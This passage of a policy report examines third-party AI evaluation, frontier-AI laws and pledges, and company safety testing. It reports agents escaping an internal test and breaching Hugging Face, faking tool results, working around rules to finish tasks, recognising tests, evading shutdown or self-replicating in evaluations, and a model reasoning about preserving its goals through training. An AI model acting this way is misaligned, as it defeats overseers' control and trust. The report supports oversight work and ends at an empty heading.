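The main argument for paid evaluators is scale. METR lists 25 technical staff besides its leadership. If it placed six at each of the four companies in its pilot, it would have one left to develop new tests, run the time-horizon measurements and investigate incidents. METR is growing, and its *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But Anthropic's expected investment in the Accenture agreement is $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, which would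 exceed that sum in less than five months. Accenture can also hire and train people much faster than a small nonprofit.

More staff would help with work such as reading transcripts or testing safeguards, where the instructions are clear and someone else can check a sample. They would help less with judging whether research has doubled in speed, which requires rare expertise and a willingness to give the client unwelcome findings.

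The argument against payment is that a company can stop hiring an evaluator whose findings it dislikes. This may lead even an honest evaluator to choose a softer word or leave out a doubtful point, as METR did in its pilot even though it wasn't paid.

METR's experience also shows that refusing payment is only a partial solution. METR takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free model access and cannot do this work unless companies let it in. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the people it assesses, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges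 points out that an accountant with comparable ties would generally have to withdraw from an audit.

The October terms, which Anthropic announced a month after Gyges wrote, removed the company's veto over METR's publications but gave METR no authority over Anthropic's decisions. METR still seems more credible than Accenture, the other evaluator at Anthropic, because it has no product to sell and has published conclusions the company would not have chosen, including that Anthropic's July models may have crossed an early-warning threshold. Accenture would be more useful for routine testing, with a team like METR's checking a sample of its work.

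Payment would be less of a problem if developers paid into a common fund and an independent body chose the evaluators and set their fees. If four developers contributed equally, none could dismiss an evaluator or cut its fee alone. They might still all prefer lenient evaluators, so they should not control that body. Pooled funding also would not fix Accenture's conflict of interest, because the firm would still sell services built on Claude no matter who paid for the evaluation. The fund would need to exclude firms with large commercial ties to the developer they assess.

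Evaluators already receive some public money. METR's supporters include the UK's AISI, and it has a small contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks. Governments could pay for much larger teams and, unlike a pooled fund, could also require developers to admit evaluators. METR's six staff are at Anthropic by invitation, whereas the bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison can stay even if the bank wants them to leave.

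## Laws and pledges that require evaluation

By December 2026, the EU, California and New York had written rules on how developers test powerful models. Only the EU's Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators, and it allows two exemptions. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require a developer to write its own safety rules, follow them and publish a summary of what it found.

### The Seoul commitments

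Publishing safety frameworks began as a voluntary pledge. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised that before the next summit, in February 2025, they would publish a safety framework that set limits on risk and explained how they would assess their models against those limits. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within the limits. Each company could decide when to use outside evaluators.

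In March 2025, METR counted 12 of the 20 signatories as having published frameworks. IBM, Mistral and Samsung were among the eight that had not. The pledge had no penalty for missing the deadline, and a company could meet the deadline by publishing a framework that it then ignored.

When California's legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025, it found that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025, an unofficial copy of the law).

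### What the EU Code adds to the AI Act

The EU's AI Act legally requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, regardless of the provider's revenue.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out in more detail how a provider can meet these duties. The Code is voluntary, as the Georgetown research centre CSET explains. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act but can show its compliance in another way. The European Commission notes that the safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

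Signatories to the Code must have independent outsiders evaluate their models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

Either exemption could apply in many cases. Similarity depends partly on benchmark scores, and a much stronger model can score about the same as its predecessor on a saturated benchmark. The second exemption is easiest to claim when evaluators are scarce, as they are now.

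The Code covers a model's whole life, including development, so a developer must begin assessing risk before release. But the Act applies to models that a company puts on the market, and generally excludes those it uses only for internal processes. OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach, so the rules might not have covered it.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

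The threshold in the state laws is 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU figure. Their full duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

| | EU Code, safety chapter | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary way to meet binding duties, which the Commission can enforce since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
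| Who has to comply | Signatories with models above 10^25 operations | Developers above 10^26, with full duties above $500 million in revenue | The same, if they develop, deploy or operate the model at least partly in New York |
| What to assess | Risks from weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation | Catastrophic risk, using the developer's own thresholds | The same |
| Internal use | Yes, for a model bound for the market | Yes | Yes |
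| What to publish | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk | Safety framework and a report on each new model | The same |
| What to send the government | Framework and full report on each model | Summaries of internal-use assessments, normally every three months | The same every three months, plus an ownership statement every two years |
| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
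| Outside evaluation | Required, with two exemptions | Optional, but the developer must disclose how far it used it | The same |
| Enforcer and highest fine | European Commission, 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | State attorney general, $1 million per violation | State attorney general, $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Neither state law prescribes a test. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how it sets capability thresholds, uses third parties and reviews risks before it releases a model or uses it extensively internally. The developer must then follow the framework. A company that promises an outside evaluation of every model breaks the law if it skips one, but it could hardly break a promise to use outsiders "where helpful". SB 53 can therefore make a careful company's promises enforceable, but it also gives every company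 a reason to promise less.

A developer can also change its framework, and it then has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could therefore loosen a rule and rely on the change before the public knows.

SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers. A well-funded laboratory that has trained a frontier model but sells little must still publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but it does not face those penalties if it fails to.

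New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then brought it closer to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

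The same revision bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, but not its tests. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026), the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus the fees owed. A more important difference from California is that New York's new oversight office can add reporting and publication duties by rule, without a new law.

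Unlike the RAISE Act, California's law protects whistleblowers. If an employee who assesses or manages critical safety risks reports a specific and substantial danger to the authorities, the developer may not retaliate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers employees, so it may not help METR's staff at Anthropic or Apollo's at OpenAI, whom those developers do not employ.

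### Would the Hugging Face breach have been reportable?

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Developers must assess these risks in advance, but they usually have to report an incident only if someone died or was injured, or if the catastrophe happened.

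On the public evidence, the Hugging Face breach met neither condition. The only other clause that could apply covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The clause excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. Prosecutors could argue that OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception, and that some agents faked tool results in their transcripts. OpenAI could answer that these were small trials that did not raise the risk of a catastrophe.

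OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to tell California about the best-documented escape from an internal agent test. It publicly disclosed the escape within a day of linking the agents to the breach, while the law allows 15 days for reportable incidents. The EU Code covers more kinds of serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, which signatories should report within five days of learning of the model's role.

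### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six company leaders signed a voluntary accord on how developers should control frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should each check that this monitoring works. A committee of independent directors should receive all their reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

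The second and fourth layers would have been relevant at OpenAI. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee that heard directly from the staff who raised the warnings could have asked the executives why they dismissed them.

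The accord goes further than SB 53 because it calls for an outside check on every signatory. The check covers the company's controls, which matter as much as the model's behaviour. But the accord is a page long without the signatures, and it sets no deadline, penalty or duty to publish the evaluator's findings. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

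| Instrument | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 01.AI, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, MiniMax, Mistral, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu | Alibaba and DeepSeek, among others |
| EU Code, as of August 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and others; xAI signed only the safety chapter | Meta refused publicly |
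| White House accord, 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Microsoft and Amazon, whose leaders attended the lunch |

Meta's position changed more than any other company's. It refused the EU Code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. A year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the White House accord and circulated the draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The two positions are consistent if Meta's objection was to regulators enforcing such promises. Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code, which has legal consequences, but not the accord, which has none. A list of signatories is therefore a poor guide to which companies test most carefully.

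### Two invented companies

Suppose a developer trains a model in 2027 with 3 × 10^26 operations. The developer earned $4 billion the year before, operates in both states and the EU, and has signed the EU Code. Its staff start using the model in March and its customers in June.

The developer needs a published safety framework and a New York disclosure statement, and it must notify the European Commission that the model is above the EU threshold. While only its staff use the model, it sends each state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks. On a three-month schedule, a summary of a March assessment might not arrive until June, when customers get the model. At OpenAI, less than two weeks passed between the restart of the cyber tests and the end of the break-in at Hugging Face.

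When the developer releases the model in June, it must publish the results of its risk assessments and disclose how much outsiders were involved. A system card is enough to meet both states' requirements. The developer sends the EU's AI Office a fuller report, and an outside evaluator must have tested the model unless an exemption applies.

Suppose a start-up with 12 employees rents this model from the developer and builds a browser agent on it. The agent logs in to customers' accounts, compares prices and places orders.

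| Duty | Developer | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | No |
| Assess catastrophic or systemic risks | Yes | No |
| Report on risks from internal use | Yes | No |
| Use an outside evaluator | Under the EU Code, unless exempt | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | No, though anyone may report one |
| Tell users that they are dealing with an AI | For its own products in the EU | Yes, in the EU |
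| Test the browser agent for prompt injection | No | No |

The start-up has no duties under the state laws because it has not trained a frontier model. Adjusting the model with some further training would not normally change that. California's test is whether the company itself has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. The Commission's guidelines treat a company as the provider of a modified model if the change takes more than a third of the original computing power. For this model, both thresholds are 10^26 operations, so a start-up that used 10^22 would be at one ten-thousandth of either.

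Some duties affect the start-up indirectly. The AI Act requires the developer to tell companies that build on its model what the model can and cannot do, and the state laws require the developer to publish the model's intended uses. The developer can also require tests by contract. The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems would apply if the start-up sold its agent for screening job applicants, but shopping is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

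The last row matters most to the start-up's customers. The developer may have tested its own browser agent against hidden instructions, but the start-up's scaffold has different tools, permissions and filters, and none of these laws or pledges requires anyone to test the model in that scaffold. If a hostile web page made the agent send 1,000 customers' addresses to a stranger, the start-up might have to report a data breach under privacy law, but it would not have to show that it had ever tested for the attack. This gap is deliberate because the laws are aimed at catastrophes, but it means that hardly anyone outside a small group of model developers has a legal duty to evaluate agents.

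### Evidence of compliance and enforcement

SB 53 has been in force for 11 months, and most of the information it produces is confidential. Incident reports, summaries of internal risks and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public-records law. California's first anonymised account of incidents is due from January 1, 2027, and New York's is due from January 1, 2028. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that California would have to rely on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

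In the best-known complaint so far, The Midas Project, a nongovernmental watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI said it had complied. The two sides disagreed over how to read the framework, which shows how hard it is to enforce a rule that the company wrote and can interpret.

Google's missing model cards are easier to check. SB 53 requires a company to publish a report by the day it makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to others. Five days after its release, Gemini 4 Neon had no entry on Google DeepMind's list of model cards. If Neon meets the law's definition of a frontier model and Google had not published the required summaries elsewhere, Google missed the deadline. Google may also have missed it for Gemini 4 Argon, whose safety report came out 13 days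 after Google announced that selected defenders could use the model. The law exempts models that a company shares mainly for development or evaluation, but Google offered Argon to defenders as a working tool.

Even a successful prosecution might do little to deter a large developer, because the fines in the state laws are too small to do so by themselves. The hypothetical developer earns about $11 million a day. If the new model would raise that by a tenth, releasing it one day early would bring in an extra $1.1 million, slightly more than California's maximum fine for one violation. The EU's maximum fine would be $120 million, or about 109 days of that extra income. Fines for several violations would add up, and a public finding that the company had misled regulators could cost it more than either fine.

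There is little evidence yet on whether the accord has changed what developers do. Anthropic and OpenAI both brought in outside evaluators that autumn, but their chief executives had promised to do so before they signed.

### Should audits be compulsory?

In July 2026, six members of the House of Representatives from both parties proposed that developers of the most powerful models submit them to independent security audits. The Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors and create a post to oversee AI security, Reuters reported. Senator Mark Warner proposed that the National Security Agency test such models before release. A third proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a dangerous model. That power would be of little use unless someone noticed the danger. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by the end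 of its term on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

The case for compulsory audits is that companies decide what outsiders see when audits are voluntary, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach. If every developer had to admit auditors, none would fall behind its competitors by doing so. Accrediting auditors might also reduce conflicts of interest, if the government excluded firms like Accenture that sell services built on the model they assess.

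Opponents of compulsory audits can point out that nobody yet knows how to audit a model's alignment. Cotra's objection that developers make no standardised claims for an auditor to confirm or refute applies equally to compulsory audits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly argues that the third-party audits and severe-risk evaluations in OpenAI's proposed federal framework depend on prerequisites the proposal does not state. If a law required audits before these prerequisites existed, auditors would probably check only that the paperwork was complete, and a developer could then present a certificate as proof that its model was safe. There are also too few qualified auditors, and rushed accreditation would favour large consulting firms over small specialists.

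These objections are strong against auditing a model's intentions but much weaker against auditing a company's controls. An auditor can try to reach the internet from a test environment, order a halt and time it, or check how staff responded to a sample of alerts, all without a settled theory of alignment. OpenAI's mechanism for halting a model failed in September, and a drill could have revealed the fault beforehand. Anthropic wrongly believed that its cyber tests were offline, which an inspector could have discovered in an afternoon. The House proposal's focus on security is therefore a sensible place to start, provided the audits cover research models as well as those a company intends to sell.

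## Meta, xAI, Microsoft and the Chinese developers

The law leaves most decisions about testing to developers, so companies with similar products can test them very differently. Among developers outside the leading three, Meta now publishes the fullest set of tests, and xAI publishes some. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai disclose almost nothing about dangerous capabilities in their flagship models, though they may test more than they publish.

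The main comparative source is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index covers evidence up to June 3, 2026, but newer documents are available for Meta and xAI.

| Developer and model | Date of evidence | Public safety framework | Agent tests of dangerous capability | Agent tests of unwanted behaviour | Methods and results | Outside test with the developer's help |
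|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Muse Spark | April 2026, with a report on version 1.1 in July | Yes | Cyberattacks, biology, AI research | Yes, including sabotage | Both | Yes, by several named organisations |
| xAI, Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | Yes | Cyberattacks; AI research only as a useful skill | No | Brief methods, full scores | Yes, on cyberattacks, by unnamed evaluators |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | June 2026 | No | One cyber score, not presented as a risk test | None found | Score only | No |
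| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | June 2026 | No | None found | None found | No | None found |
| DeepSeek, V4 | June 2026 | No | None found | None found | No | None found |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | June 2026 | No | None found | None found | No | None found |

"None found" means the institute found no public mention. Z.ai told the institute that it ran its final safety evaluations on the same version of GLM-5 that it released, but did not describe them. Alibaba has disclosed a case in which an agent acted without permission, and the institute's reviewers thought the company had dealt with the problem properly.

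### Meta's tests of Muse Spark

Meta has changed the most. According to the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, Meta said it had tested whether Llama 4, its flagship model in 2025, could help with weapons, but gave no methods. Meta did not mention tests of AI research or scheming. In April 2026, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a much more rigorous safety framework and a long report on Muse Spark. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines catastrophic outcomes in three areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control.

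The cyber tests gave the model a Linux computer with standard hacking tools. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, it had up to 30 attempts at each challenge, so its score depends on how many attempts are counted.

Meta rated Muse Spark without safeguards "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons because it couldn't rule out that releasing the model would substantially help an attacker. With safeguards, it rated the risk "moderate or lower". For loss of control, Meta considered the model's research abilities too limited to speed up AI development beyond what the company could evaluate. It also tested whether the model would sabotage AI research or try to copy itself out of Meta's systems. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) kept the loss-of-control rating at "moderate or lower".

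Meta has also used tests designed by others. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* reports that Meta tested Muse Spark in complex, high-stakes scenarios before release, using PropensityBench, which researchers at the university built with Scale AI.

Meta helped Apollo Research get access to Muse Spark. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo looked for sabotage, covert actions and deliberate underperformance, among other things. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* says that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model Apollo had examined before. Meta then checked 20 evaluations and found that recognising the test affected the model's behaviour in three. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to launch.

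Meta's check partly answers the objection that Anthropic reports evaluation awareness without estimating its effect. A developer that knows which tests are affected can discount those and keep the rest. But Meta ran the check itself, and its method could have missed effects in the other 17 evaluations.

Meta also told the Future of Life Institute that its outside tests finished before broad internal use of the model. OpenAI said its tests of GPT-5.5 finished afterwards. If both answers are accurate, Meta followed the better order, because internal use carries its own risks.

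The results for Muse Spark may not apply to its successors. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) presented the two models in October as the company's most capable so far and as built for agentic tasks. Pogorelec (2026) reported on the safeguards Meta described for them in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*.

### Why xAI's research tests serve a different purpose

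xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) shows how a company can run many of the same tests as the leading developers and use them for something else. The card came out on August 12. By then xAI was trading as SpaceXAI.

xAI's cyber testing follows the leaders' practice fairly closely. xAI first measured the model's ability with the usual safeguards off. The model scored 79.7% on CyberGym, in which an agent reproduces known software flaws, and 39.8% on CVE-Bench, in which it exploits flaws in web applications. xAI then tested the safeguards separately. With them on, the model complied with 6.9% of harmful or dual-use hacking requests and refused none of the harmless ones. Outside evaluators, whom xAI doesn't name, had access to an unrestricted version, and xAI says they corroborated its findings.

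The card also covers AI research. One internal test has 29 tasks drawn from the work of xAI's engineers, such as diagnosing reward hacking in a training run. Grok 4.6 scored 61.1% and its predecessor 57.1%, a difference of about one task. In another trial, an earlier version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours trying to make its own chat service faster. It worked through 297 possible changes and proposed seven to the engineers. Three are now in use, and together they made prompt processing 3.1% faster and text generation 1.5% faster.

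xAI measures whether its agents can speed up AI research. It presents the results under the heading "R&D enablement", as evidence that the model is useful. The card does not compare them with any safety threshold, and a high score has no stated consequence. OpenAI used similar tasks to decide whether GPT-6 Astra had crossed a threshold that requires safeguards.

The two tests of unwanted behaviour are much more limited. One measures how often the model lies under pressure, and the rate rose from 0.67% for Grok 4.5 to 1.90% for this model. The other measures how often it abandons a correct answer when a user insists on a wrong one. Neither test gives the model tools, so neither can show whether an agent would delete files without permission or get round a refusal. This is a serious gap because xAI promotes the model as able to complete long tasks on its own.

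The lack of a section on loss of control in xAI's August card is also a gap by the company's own standard. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) lists loss of control as one of two main risks, and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) had a section on it in April.

xAI has adopted at least one shared tool. The Future of Life Institute recorded in late 2025 that xAI had used Inspect, the UK government's evaluation software, in its cyber tests of Grok 4. This is clearer evidence of Inspect's use inside a developer than there is for Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and it shows that good software for running tests can spread without a full set of tests.

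### Microsoft, Amazon and Moonshot

The Index leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. Microsoft and Amazon published safety frameworks in February 2025, by the deadline in the Seoul commitments. Moonshot did not sign those commitments.

Microsoft introduced a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models in September 2026. THE Journal reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and it must fail a task if it can only complete it by working around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

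The second rule addresses what went wrong at OpenAI in July, when agents looked for other ways to finish tasks they could not complete honestly. To check whether its models follow the rule, Microsoft would need something like OpenAI's test with planted targets. The published code gives outsiders a standard against which to judge the results.

### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute gathers evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. It also sends each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, but for the first time xAI did not. A panel of seven experts then assigns letter grades. The experts grade only the areas they know and decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

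No company did better than a C+ overall. In risk assessment, which covers tests of dangerous capabilities, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai all failed.

The panel's criticisms of the leaders are more informative than the grades. None of the nine companies reported a human uplift trial for the model under review. In such a trial, researchers give some people access to the model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how well the two groups perform a task related to a dangerous activity. Anthropic had run trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, the model the Index graded. Without a trial, a developer has to guess how much a model that scores well on biology questions would help someone in a laboratory.

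The Index also found no independent review of any company's own evaluations of these models. A new Illinois law, SB 315, should partly change this. From 2028, large developers will have to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they have followed their own safety frameworks. An auditor could confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but a company that promised weak tests could still pass.

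One reviewer objected to an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and to companies not explaining how they choose which risks to test. The institute also found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. Tests are less useful if a bad result no longer obliges the company to act. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the retreat from these pledges as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

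### What public documents can and cannot show

The main objection to the Index is that it may mistake secrecy for neglect. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are true. The grading scale makes this problem worse, because an F in risk assessment stands for "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled", even though a company's silence is evidence only about what it publishes.

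Mistral, for example, signed the EU Code of Practice, so if its models are large enough to qualify, officials in Brussels may have a safety framework and reports that the institute's reviewers never saw.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a company can describe its tests well but run them badly. The institute ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, using evidence up to June 3. An OpenAI team had already seen an early sign of the Hugging Face breach in late May, but the panel could not have learned this from the public documents available to it.

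The reviewers graded xAI on Grok 4.1, although the company had published the Grok 4.20 card, which has a section on loss of control, nearly two months before the deadline. Similarly, Anthropic received no credit for METR's 2025 review of one of its pilot risk reports, because the Index covered only independent reviews of each company's current flagship model.

Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are also open to challenge. One rewards companies for answering the institute's survey, and the other for endorsing a statement the institute organised in 2025 against building superintelligence. A company could test its agents thoroughly and still reject that statement.

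The Index is still a sound guide to what companies disclose, though a weak one to how safely they operate. Its broad tiers agree with the underlying documents, which the institute reproduces at length and anyone can check. Small differences in score, such as Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba's 0.87, mean little. The institute's own report gives OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in one place and a C+ in another.

### Chinese rules and what they leave out

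Comparing published frameworks puts Chinese developers at a particular disadvantage, because they report much of what they do to regulators. National rules require filings about algorithms, security assessments before deployment, labels on generated content and records of training data. Penalties can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out how to carry out the security assessment. It is formally voluntary, but regulators use it to judge compliance. The Future of Life Institute suggests that this system may partly explain why Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments.

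A Chinese model with no published safety framework may therefore have passed an official assessment. But these rules mainly address content, data and refusals. According to the institute, no binding national rule or adopted standard explicitly covers risks such as loss of control or help with weapons.

Draft and advisory documents come closer to requiring tests for dangerous abilities. A proposed Shanghai standard lists malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication among the dangerous abilities of large models, but it requires testing only for how much a model would help with cyberattacks. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 asks developers to test regularly for loss of control but does not require it. A Shenzhen regulation requires advance assessment of high-risk applications, but it does not apply to the models of Alibaba, DeepSeek or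 Z.ai because those companies are based elsewhere.

The lack of public tests is a gap, and the absence of a legal duty explains it at least as well as indifference does. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which xAI and Anthropic use to measure cyber risk, but it presented the score as a sign of ability. Z.ai can already run the benchmark. To use it as a risk test, the company would need to set a threshold and decide what to do if the model crossed it.

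### The Shanghai laboratory's agent tests

Chinese researchers outside these companies have published much more. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models for the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute. Eight of the models came from Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, and the rest from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The February 2026 version covers cyberattacks, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication.

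The researchers first tested agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks with Cybench, which Anthropic and Meta also use. Agents quickly solved easy and medium challenges but consistently failed those that required long planning or complex analysis of unfamiliar programs. They tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they were poor at working out what had gone wrong. The researchers then built 32 environments in which an agent must find a weakness and turn it into a working attack without help. This task is closer than separate puzzles to the danger that most worries governments.

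The self-replication test measures whether an agent can set up a working copy of itself on another machine without supervision. A new version adds a persistent threat of shutdown to see whether it changes the agent's behavior.

A third group of tests concerns agents that change as they work. An agent with long-term memory may store an unsafe shortcut because it once succeeded, then use it again. An agent that writes its own tools may reuse a dangerous tool. Liu and colleagues found that reminding agents to be safe gave only superficial protection against these changes. They also watched agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that interacting there might not make them less safe. The memory result matters for any company that tests an agent only at release and then lets it accumulate months of experience.

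The report also draws on Western work, citing METR's original time-horizon trend as a reason to test new models often. Its own results began to go out of date within months. The researchers stopped adding models on January 31, 2026, and by June the Future of Life Institute was grading GLM-5 instead of the GLM-4.7 they had tested. They also tested models that had already been released, so their results could not have delayed a launch. The laboratory's tests cover some areas that Chinese developers leave out, but no developer has to act on the results.

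### When anyone can download the model

Seven of the 13 models in the Shanghai tests are open-weight, which means that anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. This weakens the developer's evidence. A company that hosts its own model can filter requests, close an attacker's account or withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous, but it cannot do any of this with copies that people have already downloaded.

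An attacker can also try as many times as the hardware allows, so a test that allowed only one attempt per task would badly understate the danger wherever a failed attempt does the attacker little harm and success is easy to recognise.

The new owner can also train the model further to remove its refusals, so a high refusal rate at release is weak evidence about the versions people will later use. Further training can damage the model by accident as well. Liu and colleagues found that models became dishonest even on unrelated subjects when only 1% to 5% of the training data was flawed. If a company trains a model on 10,000 examples of its own, as few as 100 bad ones could be enough.

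Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer should therefore test it with its refusals removed and after training it to do dangerous tasks well. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI already run some tests on versions with reduced safety training. They do this to measure ability, but for an open-weight developer it is close to testing the product itself. Anyone who then alters the model needs to repeat the behaviour tests, though the law rarely requires it.

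Outsiders can evaluate open-weight models without permission, which is a large advantage. METR has tested DeepSeek and Qwen models without their developers' involvement and without the kind of limits that OpenAI placed on its outside investigators. Other researchers can download the same version and repeat the work, while a closed model may change or become unavailable.

Outsiders lack the developer's records. In October 2026, Apollo Research reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will shape future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. Outsiders can find such reasoning by running the model, but they would need Z.ai's training logs to learn whether it ever changed the outcome of training.

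## The AI Agent Index and what 30 agent products disclose

Most companies that sell AI agents build them on models trained by other companies, so the model developer's tests cover only part of the product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) records what the makers of 30 prominent agent products had made public, including how they tested them.

### How 95 candidates became 30 products

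The researchers found 95 candidates by using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to search for significant agents, then compared these with other lists. To qualify, a product had to pursue broad goals with little supervision, make changes through its tools and adapt to different tasks. In practice, it had to make at least three tool calls reliably on its own. It also had to be available to the public, usable without programming skills and suitable for general work. It needed some sign of importance as well, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion.

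Twelve of the 30 products, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, are chat assistants with tools. Five mainly operate a browser or a device. The other 13 are enterprise platforms, which businesses use to build agents for work such as sales and customer support.

The AI Agent Index has 45 fields for each of 30 products, or 1,350 in total, on subjects ranging from price to safety testing. Seven of its authors filled in the fields, and a second person reviewed every entry. They used public information up to December 31, 2025, and ran no tests of their own. They wrote "None found" where they found nothing public, and "None" only where they had confirmed that something did not exist. In mid-December they sent the draft entries to the developers and allowed four weeks for corrections. About 23% of the developers responded, but the authors received substantive comments on only four products.

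### Which safety information was missing

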